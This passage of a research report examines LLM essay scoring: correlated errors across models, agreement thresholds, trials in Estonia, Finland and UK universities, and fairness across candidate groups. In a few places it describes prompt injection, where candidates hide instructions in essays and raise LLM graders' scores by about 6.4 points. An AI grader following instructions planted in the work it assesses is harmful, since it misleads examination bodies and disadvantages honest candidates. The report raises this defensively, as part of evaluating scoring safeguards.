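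Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more likely to coincide, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

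Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested what this does to a panel. Nine LLMs from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

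effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges, and two judges are equivalent to about 1.4. A tenth judge would add only about 0.03.

All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 63% of the items that divided the panel. Errors correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60, the figure used in the example above.

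Models that score essays also tend to misjudge the same ones. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 downloadable LLMs score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The typical model missed the human score by two or more points on 9% of the essays. On 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models missed by that much. If the misses had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such essays. The models scored 24 of the 36 too low, and these were mostly long, with a median of 674 words. They scored the other 12 too high, and these were mostly short.

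Nearly two-thirds of the 36 essays had a human score of 5 or 6, so the shared failures mainly affected strong writers. All the models bunched their scores in the middle of the scale, and they gave an average of 4 to essays that human readers had scored 6. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the same bunching with GRE essays. Averaging the scores of two such models would still score the best essays too low.

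Models can also share a bias towards low scores. Sunkavalli tested 11 LLMs on four sets of English essays, and every model scored below the human readers on every set. On average, the models' scores were too low by 12% to 31% of the score range, while the two trained human readers differed from each other by about 1%. Even the average of the two least harsh models' scores would have been about 14% too low. An examination body could correct this bias with a sample of human scores, but it couldn't discover it by comparing the two models' scores.

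Shared marking instructions can also cause different models to fail together. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added three sentences to the instructions for a computer-vision examination, telling the model to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for work that didn't run correctly. Of 17 open models from six families, 14 had an average error of at least 8 points out of 35, and three gave almost everyone zero. The leading commercial models from three companies became harsher but remained usable. On a second examination, the same sentences made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better, because most had been too generous before. A trial on real answers would expose a failure this large, but a subtler flaw in a shared marking guide could go unnoticed.

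### Why some of these correlations are too high

Measured error correlations can exaggerate how much two models have in common. Most studies treat a human score as correct. If the person misjudged the essay, two models that scored it accurately both appear to be wrong, in the same direction and by the same amount. Even if the errors of the two models and the person are all independent and have the same variance, the models' apparent errors, measured against the person's scores, will correlate at 0.5.

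This affects the result from Kim and colleagues that looks most like essay marking, in which 20 LLMs rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, and some of that correlation probably comes from the human ratings. The 36 misjudged essays are also affected, since the human readers may have been too impressed by length.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three LLMs on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. This is weak evidence about marking, because forecasting models can share an error without reasoning badly. If two models both sensibly put the chance of an event at 60% and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.6.

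Kohli's figure of 0.39 is more trustworthy because the standard was the majority view of 100 people, which one person's mistake would hardly change. However, those people judged the logic of single sentences, and the result may not hold for essay marks.

### Two machines of different design

The case for two automated readers is strongest when the two systems work in different ways. In the study by Rangel and Davalos, combining LLMs did not improve agreement with human scores. The best single model reached a QWK of 0.604, while the median score of the three best models reached 0.594 and that of 17 models reached 0.535. Adding the essay's word count to the average of the three best models, and using 100 human-scored essays to set the scale, raised QWK to 0.758. Two human readers reach about 0.745 on such essays. Without the word count, the same procedure reached only 0.621.

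So essay length, a crude measurement that differed from the LLMs, improved agreement with human readers more than 14 extra LLMs did. It helped because the models gave length much less weight than the human readers did. Closer agreement does not necessarily make the scores more valid, and Rangel and Davalos themselves advise against using length to score essays when the result has consequences, since students could simply write more. Richer measurements may be more defensible. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, improved on their baseline models by giving an LLM measurements of the essay's language, and Karjus and colleagues regard LLMs and statistical language tools as complementary.

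Pairing a feature-based engine with an LLM could also restore some of the protection that comes from disagreement between two readers. BABEL's gibberish might get a 5 from the engine and a much lower score from a current LLM. A hidden instruction might raise the LLM's score but would hardly change the engine's. In both cases, the difference in scores could send the essay to a human reader. But both systems tend to reward length and elaborate vocabulary to some extent, so a long, polished essay with a weak argument could score too high on both.

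Voting among LLMs also sometimes works. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, tested 27 LLMs on 87 German law scripts and found combinations that raised QWK by up to 0.15 over their best member, though the sample was small and covered only two law cases. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), a study of question answering, found that a vote among different models was mostly better than the worst member and worse than the best. Voting removes errors peculiar to one model but not errors that most of them share, so it helps most when the models are about equally good and make different errors.

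An exam body could instead choose two models with opposite biases. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such a pair improved results even though combining more models had not been enough. But biases change from one examination to another, so those that cancel out in one year group might not in another. In Estonia, Karjus and colleagues found both Gemini models harsher than human readers on the ninth-grade essays but not on the twelfth-grade ones.

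Frequent disagreement between two models is not enough to make them count as two readings either. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found that the highest correlation between two LLMs' total scores for student essays was 0.49, and that none of the models agreed reliably with human readers on individual criteria. Such a pair would send many essays to adjudication because both models were poor readers.

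### Errors that human readers share

Human readers are not independent of each other either. They study the same marking guide and sample essays, and often have a similar education. In the American essays that Rangel and Davalos used, human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, so two readers may well overrate the same long essay.

Some texts are also hard for both people and models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 LLMs and people classified texts. In the studies where people were more consistent, the models' average agreement with a human fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. A human and a machine will therefore sometimes fail on the same text, though disagreement between two machines can still identify some of the hard cases.

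Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies an error correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.17. But this estimate favors people, because Kohli drew the ten answers at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, as if individuals were interchangeable, and treated the majority answer of those same 100 people as correct.

The definition of a true score also favours people, because it treats a habit shared by all human readers as part of the truth but one shared by all machines as an error. Someone who thinks that people overvalue length could argue that the LLMs judged the long essays better. The statistical argument shows that two similar machines estimate the judgement of qualified readers poorly, but not that this judgement is right. The judgement of qualified readers matters to examination bodies because they promise candidates a score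 that reflects it.

Another advantage of human readers is that an examining body can pair them in many different ways. If a teacher dislikes informal writing, this affects only the bundles they read, and their partner may not share the dislike. If two machines both score informal writing too low, the error affects every candidate who writes informally. Once somebody finds the error, though, the machines' consistency makes it easier to correct for everyone.

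The strongest evidence for machine readers concerns their accuracy. On the computer-vision examination, two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best LLM differed from the average of the two by 1.64. This comparison favours the LLM, because averaging the graders removes some of their error, but the LLM also did better than a human grader in a test that allowed for this. Baumartz and colleagues found that, on 91 of 103 marking criteria, their best combination of model and instructions could replace one human reader without lowering agreement. These results are good reasons to let a machine replace one of two human readers. Replacing the second as well requires other evidence, because the accuracy of each machine doesn't show how often both are wrong together.

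### How low the correlation would have to be

None of the examination bodies' rules described earlier sets a maximum correlation between two readers' errors. A sensible test would compare the second machine with the human reader it replaces. The examination body would have both machines and an ordinary human reader score the same answers, then measure each one's errors against the average score from a separate panel of experienced readers. The two machines' errors should correlate no more strongly than the first machine's errors do with the human reader's.

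The panel needs several readers because of the false correlation described above. If everyone's error variance is the same, the errors of two unrelated machines will appear to correlate at 0.5 when measured against one panel member, 0.17 against the average of five and 0.09 against the average of ten. The false correlation inflates the machine–machine and machine–human figures to a similar degree, so comparing them is still useful.

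For ordinary errors, a correlation of about 0.2 between the two machines' errors would be a reasonable target if the machines are as accurate as people. Averaging their scores would then remove 40% of the error variance, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. Serious failures need a stricter limit. If each machine fails on 5% of answers and the correlation is 0.2, both fail on 1.2% of answers, almost five times as many as if their failures were independent. Keeping joint failures to about twice the independent rate would require a correlation of around 0.05.

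A trial of 2,000 answers would be large enough to reveal a serious problem. It should produce about 5 joint failures if the machines fail independently, 24 if their failures correlate at 0.2 and 62 if they correlate at 0.6. If the ordinary reader and a panel of five each read every answer, the trial would take 12,000 human readings. The sample should include plenty of very good, very long and unusual answers, because shared failures seem to be concentrated among them. The body would also have to repeat at least part of the trial whenever a model changed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

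Two general LLMs would probably fail this test at present, judging by Kohli's average of 0.39. An LLM paired with a feature-based engine might pass, but the pair would need testing on the specific examination.

Even a pair that passed a trial on honest answers might not be safe against candidates who set out to deceive it, because such a trial measures accidental failures. If a candidate hides an instruction in an essay and both readers are LLMs, both scores may rise, even if their correlation was low in the trial. A person reading the essay would have a good chance of noticing the instruction.

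Other reasons for a human reader don't depend on the correlation. Ofqual's rules require human judgement, candidates expect it, and the law may give them a right to it. Even an exam body not bound by such rules would need people to settle the disagreements and to supply the scores used to check the machines.

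## How closely automated scores match human scores

Before an examination body replaces one of two human readers with software, it usually has the software score answers that two people have already scored. It then measures how well the software agrees with a person and how well the two people agree with each other. If the two figures are close, the software can replace one reader without making the scores much less consistent.

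### The thresholds of 2012

ETS researchers put numbers on this comparison in 2012. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, summarise the main ones:

- The QWK between the software and a human reader should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human readers.
- The SMD between the software's scores and the human scores should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

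At 0.70, the software accounts for about half of the variation in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). The limit on the loss matters most for tasks on which people agree very well. If two readers reach a QWK of 0.90, software at 0.72 clears 0.70 but is clearly worse than the reader it would replace. The SMD limit detects software that ranks candidates correctly but scores them all too generously or too harshly.

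The ETS researchers also recommended several checks that can't be summarized in one number. An examination body should first check the quality of the human scores, then check whether the software's scores relate to scores on the rest of the test as human scores do. It should also test the software on different tasks and groups of candidates, and simulate how final results would change if the software's scores replaced human ones.

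Later research has mostly been narrower. According to Wilkens and colleagues, most studies use the same set of English essays and tend to report only QWK. The essays come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a contest Kaggle hosted in 2012. By 2022, the best system had reached a QWK of 0.82 on them.

### What noisy human scores do to the test

Suppose two readers' scores correlate at 0.80 and their errors are independent. True scores then account for 80% of the variance in each reader's scores, and perfect software, which always gave the true score, would correlate with one reader at only √0.80, or 0.89. On a harder task, where two readers correlate at 0.50, perfect software would reach 0.71 and barely pass the first threshold. (These calculations use the ordinary correlation, which equals QWK when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread.)

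The thresholds can also be too lenient. In the first example, software that correlates with a reader at 0.70 meets both QWK requirements. But its correlation with the true scores is 0.70/0.89, or 0.78, so it shares 61% of its variance with them, while a human reader shares 80%. The share of variance unrelated to the true scores is therefore nearly twice as large for the software (39% against 20%), although agreement is only 0.10 lower.

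Agreement figures also depend on how much the candidates' scores vary. If software typically errs by 2 marks and the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 4, its scores correlate with the true scores at 0.89. With the same typical error in a group whose standard deviation is 2, the correlation drops to 0.71. An examination body that compares a figure from a selective examination with one from a national test may therefore mistake a difference between the groups of candidates for a difference in the software.

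Averaging the scores of several readers reduces the noise in human scores. Wilkens and colleagues used 27,000 examination essays from the Test de connaissance du français, a certificate of French, each scored by two people. They ran a further test on 961 essays that none of their models had seen, each scored by at least nine people. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.64, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.94, so inconsistency among human readers can explain very little of any remaining disagreement between human and automated scores.

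Their method, which they applied to eight model designs, covers more of the ETS list than most. They group the essays by whether the two human readers gave the same level, adjacent levels or levels two apart, which shows whether the models fail on the essays that people find hard. They test calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 essays, it gives about 900 of them the right level. Calibration matters for any examination that sends only low-confidence answers to people, as the state tests in Texas do. They also test whether errors depend on characteristics that should be irrelevant, such as a candidate's gender or native language.

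Few studies have such a panel, and most rely on the scores of one or two people.

### School-leaving examinations in Estonia and Finland

The Estonian study by Karjus and colleagues covered two whole year groups who took a trial examination in spring 2024. Two people scored each of 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays on nine criteria, for a total out of 27. The researchers compared each model's total with the average of the two human totals, which had a mean of 16.1 across the ninth-grade essays and 13.9 across the twelfth-grade essays.

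| Model | Grade | Average difference from human score | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 9 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

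The researchers call the average difference "bias", but it measures only how generous or harsh a model's scores were overall, not whether it treated groups of students differently. On average, GPT-4.1 scored the ninth-grade examination 1.7 points too high and the twelfth-grade examination 4.7 points too high. Twelfth-graders have to meet a higher standard under a very similar marking guide, and the model may not have adjusted its scoring enough. When the researchers told it not to be lenient, the twelfth-grade excess fell only to 4.3 points.

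GPT-4.1's average error in the twelfth grade was 4.97 points, hardly more than the average by which its scores exceeded the human ones. Nearly all its errors must therefore have been scores that were too high. Subtracting a constant would remove much of the problem, but the constant from the ninth grade would have been far too small.

The last column of the table reports a loose test. The bottom of the human range is the sum of the lower of the two human scores on each criterion, and the top is the sum of the higher scores. If two readers both gave a total of 14, but each scored three criteria one point higher than the other did, the range would run from 11 to 17. Even so, between 32% and 64% of the models' totals fell outside the human range, so the paper's conclusion that the models were "always" within it is wrong.

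Another of the paper's comparisons is biased against the models. For each criterion, it compares their errors with how far each human reader's score was from the average of the two readers' scores. Each reader's own score makes up half of that average, which pulls the average towards it. If a model and two readers were equally accurate and made independent errors, the model's score would typically be about 1.7 times as far from the average as either reader's. On vocabulary, the models came close to the human figure despite this bias, so they may have been at least as accurate as a typical reader.

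On the language criteria, the feature-based formulas matched or beat the LLMs, most clearly on punctuation, spelling and formatting. The formulas had the advantage of learning from human scores on the same examination and being able to give fractions of a point, while the LLMs had to choose a whole number. The human readers were not especially consistent either. In the real 2024 final-year examination, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reader.

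None of these figures accounts for dishonest answers. In the same study, prompt injection raised scores by an average of 6.4 points, more than the average error of any model in the table.

In *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026) had GPT-4o score 1,016 answers to a question from the geography paper of Finland's national matriculation examination. Students had to describe three types of rainfall and name a characteristic of the places where each occurs. Answers averaged 170 words, and the official guide allowed five points for each type. The researchers gave the model that guide and relevant textbook passages, had it score every answer five times, and used the most frequent score.

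GPT-4o's scores correlated with the official ones at 0.87. They matched exactly on 23% of the answers, came within two points on 75%, and were at least five points off on 3%. GPT-4o scored 54% of the answers higher than the official score and 23% lower.

Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra consider a gap of two points out of 15 comparable to the usual differences between human readers. But they did not measure those differences on these answers, so nobody can tell whether the model meets the ETS limit on lost agreement. The official scores are otherwise a good standard, because a teacher marks each answer first and a team of external examiners then makes the final assessment.

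The task also suited automated scoring. The official guide lists 24 keywords, and the range of keywords in an answer correlated with the official score at 0.83. A program that counted them would have ordered the answers almost as well as GPT-4o did. The model made keyword-related errors in only 3.4% of answers. In about half of these, students had used the right terms incorrectly and the model failed to detect it. In the rest, students had shown understanding without using many of the terms.

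The researchers also tested whether the model would do better in English, which makes up far more of its training text than Finnish. They translated the 254 answers it had misscored by at least three points and had it score them again. The share of all answers it scored within two points of the official score rose from 75% to 85%.

This figure exaggerates the benefit, because the other 762 answers kept their Finnish scores. The share could only go up, even if translating those answers would have made some of their scores worse. About 100 of the 254 poorly scored answers moved to within two points, and some would probably have done so after any change to the wording. A fair test would translate all 1,016 answers. Still, the result suggests that language contributed to some of the large errors, which is a reason to test a system in the language candidates will write in.

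### Undergraduate assignments at three universities

Longer essays without a list of expected points are harder to score. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. It is the full paper from the OpRaise project and was published in October. The models are much newer than those in the Estonian and Finnish studies, though their makers have since released stronger ones.

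The researchers used 153 of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, and tested the models on the other 608. The table gives the QWK for each model and university, with the SMD in brackets.

| Model | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (−0.47) | 0.33 (−0.30) | 0.41 (−0.53) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 (−0.12) | 0.32 (−0.16) | 0.38 (−0.11) |
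| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 (−0.29) | 0.28 (−0.25) | 0.35 (−0.41) |

No model reached a QWK of 0.70 at any of the three universities, and only Gemini kept its SMD within 0.15, at Cambridge and Nottingham. Of the models tested, GPT-5.4 agreed best with the human marks at Cambridge but worst at Manchester and Nottingham, so choosing a model for Manchester from Cambridge's results would have been a mistake.

Corsi and colleagues couldn't compare the models with a second marker because each assignment had a single moderated mark. They instead used older research on psychology degrees, in which the marks of two human markers had correlations ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) and just below it at Manchester Met (0.43) and Nottingham (0.46).

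AI often gave work a different degree class from the one human markers awarded. In its May announcement *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the University of Cambridge reported that AI matched the human-awarded class around half the time. The match rate calculated from the October paper's figures is 42% to 44% of the test assignments for each model. By university, it ranges from about 35% at Manchester Met to about 58% at Cambridge.

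The models' average error was 8.3 marks at Manchester Met and 5.2 at Cambridge. Manchester Met's larger share of very high and very low marks, which the models handle badly, explained only about an eighth of this gap. Corsi and colleagues estimated this by calculating what the errors would have been if the two universities had given the same mix of grades. Even on assignments with human marks in the 60s, the models' combined mark was off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

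The rest of the gap could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. If markers at Manchester Met were less consistent with one another, the models' scores would match theirs less closely even if the models performed just as well there. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes. A second, independent human mark on a few hundred of the assignments would help show how much of the gap comes from the marking.

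A narrow range of human marks can lower QWK even when the average error is the same. The models' combined mark had an average error of 5.2 marks at both Nottingham and Cambridge, but its QWK was 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.61 at Cambridge, where the human marks were more spread out.

Across the 27 prompts, Gemini's typical error varied widely, from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT-5.4's varied little, from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving the models the university's full marking guide helped none of them and increased Gemini's error by an average of 1.3 marks. Telling them what share of students usually gets each grade reduced Claude's and Gemini's errors by about half a mark but made GPT-5.4 mark more harshly. Prompts that worked well at one university did not reliably work well at another, but chance could explain much of that because the comparison included as few as 27 assignments from a university.

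Averaging the three models' scores worked about as well as using the best single model at each university. Averaging would still help a university that doesn't know which model suits it, because it would avoid the risk of picking the worst one. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Errors in the human marks account for some of that overlap.

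These results probably understate what a carefully prepared system could do. Corsi and colleagues gave the models no sample answers or further training because they wanted to test general models the way a lecturer would use them. In earlier research they cite, GPT-4 approached human levels of agreement on short essays by language learners only after it received scored examples. Trained scoring engines, such as those used in American state tests, also learn from thousands of human scores.

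### Whether AI is too generous

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) drew attention to a study with an apparently different result. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. They used two versions, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, each under four sets of prompts, and compared the marks with those of the academic who had originally marked each essay. ("Trained" in the title refers to giving ChatGPT more information in the conversation, not to changing the model itself.)

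Times Higher Education reported that the AI's average marks were higher than the human ones in all but one case, and that in one instance the two marks differed by 40 points out of 100. The overall marks were often similar on average, but the differences on the seven separate criteria were larger. The AI gave weak essays higher marks than the human markers did and strong essays lower marks, so the averages do not show how each student was affected.

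A model that pulls marks towards the middle can look generous with a weaker class and harsh with a stronger one. Suppose the model and the human marker both give an essay 62, but the model's marks change by only 3 for every 10-mark change in the human marks. If a class has a human average of 55, the model's average will be 59.9, almost five marks too high. If the human average is 70, the model's will be 64.4, more than five marks too low. Kay and colleagues deliberately picked essays from across the range of marks, so their average partly reflects how many weak and strong essays they included.

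Other studies confirm that AI markers are not always generous. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, all three models were too harsh on average at all three universities. Sunkavalli found every model harsher than the human readers on four sets of English essays. In Estonia, whether scores were too harsh or too generous depended on the model and the year group, and in Finland GPT-4o was mostly too generous.

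*GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (Cardiff University, 2026) concludes that generative AI cannot replace people in marking student work. The study used two models from the same company and 50 essays from one module, each with one human mark, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Its finding that the models' marks cluster together is much better supported, because larger studies with other models have found the same.

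### Marks that crowd towards the middle

Corsi and colleagues found that when human markers scored two assignments 10 marks apart, the models scored them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The models' combined score was 11.6 marks too high for work that human markers scored below 50, and 11.9 marks too low for first-class work, which needs at least 70.

Some of this narrowing would occur even with a marker who always gave the true score, because an extreme mark from one person is partly luck. If human marks have a reliability of 0.64, such a marker would put two essays that are 10 human marks apart only 6.4 marks apart on average. With a reliability of 0.47, the lowest figure from the older research on psychology markers, the gap would be 4.7 marks. The models' gap of 2.5 to 3 marks is well below both, so noise in the human marks is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing.

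The spread of marks supports the same conclusion, with exceptions. If the human marks have a reliability of 0.64, true scores would have 80% of their spread. The models' marks had between 46% (Gemini at Cambridge) and 83% (Claude at Nottingham) of the human spread, so Claude's marks at Nottingham were not too narrowly spread.

The pattern also appears in the Finnish results. Of the answers that officially earned 6 points out of 15, GPT-4o gave 83% a higher score and none a lower one. Of those that earned 14, it gave 69% a lower score and 10% a higher one. The model had less room to overrate a 14 than a 6, but that alone would not explain why it underrated so many of the answers that earned 14.

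In a contributory design, the marks that strong candidates lose can change their grade. If a human gives an essay 75 and the machine gives it 63, the average is 69, and the student misses a first-class mark. The essay would go to another person if the discrepancy threshold were 10 marks, but not if it were 15.

Corsi and colleagues tried two corrections to Claude's marks. Adding 3.9 to every mark raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut the average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks. Stretching the marks to match the human marks' average and spread raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 marks, more than with no correction. Stretching moves good essays up and weak ones down, but it also enlarges the errors on individual essays. A board that judged the system by QWK alone would choose the stretched marks, even though they had the largest average error.

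Explicitly telling the models to avoid bunching marks in the middle also failed to improve any of the three, and it made Claude slightly less accurate.

### Order, repeatability and surface features

The models are generally better at ranking answers than at choosing the right mark. Their rankings correlated with human rankings in both the Finnish study and the three-university study, with correlations ranging from 0.34 for GPT-5.4 at Manchester Met to 0.87 in Finland. An examination body can use a sample of human scores to correct marks that are consistently too high, but not to correct a wrong ranking.

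Models usually give similar marks when they score the same work again. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times at the lowest temperature setting. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency where 1 means identical marks, was between 0.97 and 1.00, and the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of the assignments. Kay and colleagues used ChatGPT through its ordinary website and got less consistent results. Across the seven criteria, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.50 to 0.91 for the newer GPT-5.1 Instant, with repeated marks typically varying by about five either way.

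A model can consistently give the wrong mark. The three models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the human markers.

The models' marks also depend more on measurable features of the writing than human marks do. In the three-university study, measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, length and similar features, together with the university, accounted for 11% of the variance in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks. Complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable association with human marks.

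Random noise in the human marks may explain part of the difference. But if complex sentences were only a sign of ability, the human marks should have risen with them too. A student with good ideas and plain sentences therefore has some reason to worry about an AI marker.

The evidence on essay length is less consistent, and AI does not always reward long answers more than people do. At the three universities, both people and models gave longer work higher marks. In Finland, length correlated more strongly with the official scores (0.69) than with GPT-4o's (0.56). Rangel and Davalos likewise found that LLMs gave length less weight than human readers did.

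### Using a tested system for a new examination

An examination body can't assume that a QWK of 0.80 reported elsewhere means it will get a similar result, because new questions alone can make a large difference. Wilkens and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which QWK was 0.225 lower when a system scored essays on a question it hadn't been trained on. That drop would take a system from 0.80 to below 0.58, far under the ETS threshold. General LLMs don't need training on the question, but the results from the three universities suggest that their accuracy also changes with the setting.

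Corsi and colleagues cite two research reviews, from 2025 and 2026, which found that agreement between LLM and human scores varied widely. Agreement was strongest on standard public collections of essays and markedly weaker on smaller sets of real classroom work. Researchers often reuse the public collections, and some of the essays may have been in the models' training text. Weaker human marking in classrooms could also explain part of the difference.

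An average can also hide scoring errors for the candidates whose results matter most. A licensing examination with a pass mark near the bottom of the scale needs accurate scores for weak candidates, and a scholarship examination needs them for strong ones. A model that is accurate for the many candidates in the middle may have acceptable overall figures and still pass people who should fail the licensing examination or reject people who should win the scholarship.

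The body therefore needs a trial on its own answers, in the language and format of the real examination, with results for each question and each part of the score range. The trial has to be fairly large. If the software's scores and the human scores have similar spreads and correlate at 0.70, a sample of 150 answers measures the SMD only to within about 0.12, so a measured SMD of 0.05 could reflect a true value of 0.17, which is above the limit. With 600 answers, the margin shrinks to about 0.06.

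The best LLM's accuracy on the computer-vision examination suggests that better models may well pass such a trial. But a trial of an older model can't replace a trial of a newer one, and the gap between GPT-4.1's scores for two year groups in Estonia shows that even the same model needs a new trial when the examination changes.

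## Whether automated scoring treats groups of candidates equally

A machine can agree closely with human readers overall and still score one group of candidates too high and another too low. If a group is small, or if two groups' errors cancel out, the overall QWK and SMD will barely reflect these errors. An examination body therefore has to compare machine and human scores separately for each group, such as men and women, ethnic groups or speakers of different first languages.

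Automated scoring is biased if it scores a group higher or lower than careful human readers do for work of equal quality. A gap between two groups' average scores does not by itself show bias. People who grew up speaking English usually write better English essays than people who started learning it three years ago, and an accurate reader will give them higher scores.

### Measures of fairness

The simplest measure is the SMD, calculated for one group at a time. If human readers give a group an average of 3.5, the machine gives it 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the group's SMD is −0.1/0.8, or about −0.13. That is within ETS's limit of 0.15 for all candidates together. But ETS applies a stricter limit of 0.10 to each group, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, eds., 2014).

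Another approach compares machine scores only among candidates with the same human score. For example, human raters might give a 4 to 200 essays by native speakers and 200 by other candidates, while the machine averages 4.0 for the native speakers and 3.7 for the others. A difference in ability between the groups doesn't obviously explain this gap, which researchers call the conditional score difference.

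A related test, equalized odds, compares how often the machine scores each group's essays correctly and incorrectly. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) applies it to each point on the scale. Among essays that human raters scored 4, the machine should give a 4 to the same share of boys' and girls' essays. The same should hold among essays that human raters did not score 4. If the machine gives a 4 to 60% of the boys' essays that human raters scored 4 but to 48% of the girls', the disparity is 0.12.

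These measures can disagree. Suppose a machine moves every essay's score halfway towards 3.5. A group with a human average of 4.5 then gets 4.0, and a group with an average of 2.5 gets 3.0. Judged by the SMDs, the machine seems biased against the stronger group, but two candidates with the same human score always get the same machine score, so the conditional score difference is zero. Both results are correct, because the machine doesn't use group membership but still lowers the stronger group's average by half a point.

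Comparing candidates with equal human scores can also create a false gap between groups, because human scores contain error. Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.64 and two groups average 4.2 and 3.4. A human score of 4 is more likely to be too high for an essay from the weaker group. The true scores behind those 4s average about 3.8 in the weaker group and 4.1 in the stronger one. A machine that always gave the true score would therefore seem to favour the stronger group by almost 0.3 points. The false gap equals the difference between the group averages multiplied by one minus the reliability, so it shrinks when several people score each essay.

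### E-rater on the GRE and the TOEFL

ETS researchers reported in 1999 that the scoring program e-rater gave Chinese speakers higher scores than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) repeated the comparison on the GRE with a newer version of e-rater. Average human and e-rater scores were almost identical for most groups, but not for test takers from mainland China. On the task that asks candidates to take a position on an issue, their essays averaged 3.29 from human raters and 3.74 from e-rater.

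Another ETS study used GRE essays from 2009 and 2010. The table gives some of its results for the issue task. A positive SMD means e-rater gave higher scores than the human reader.

| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
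| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

Only the figure for China exceeds the limit of 0.10, and it is almost seven times that limit. On the GRE's other task, in which candidates criticise an argument, African American candidates received average scores of 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater. In an earlier analysis, that gap was up to 0.18 standard deviations. Differences between men and women raised no concern.

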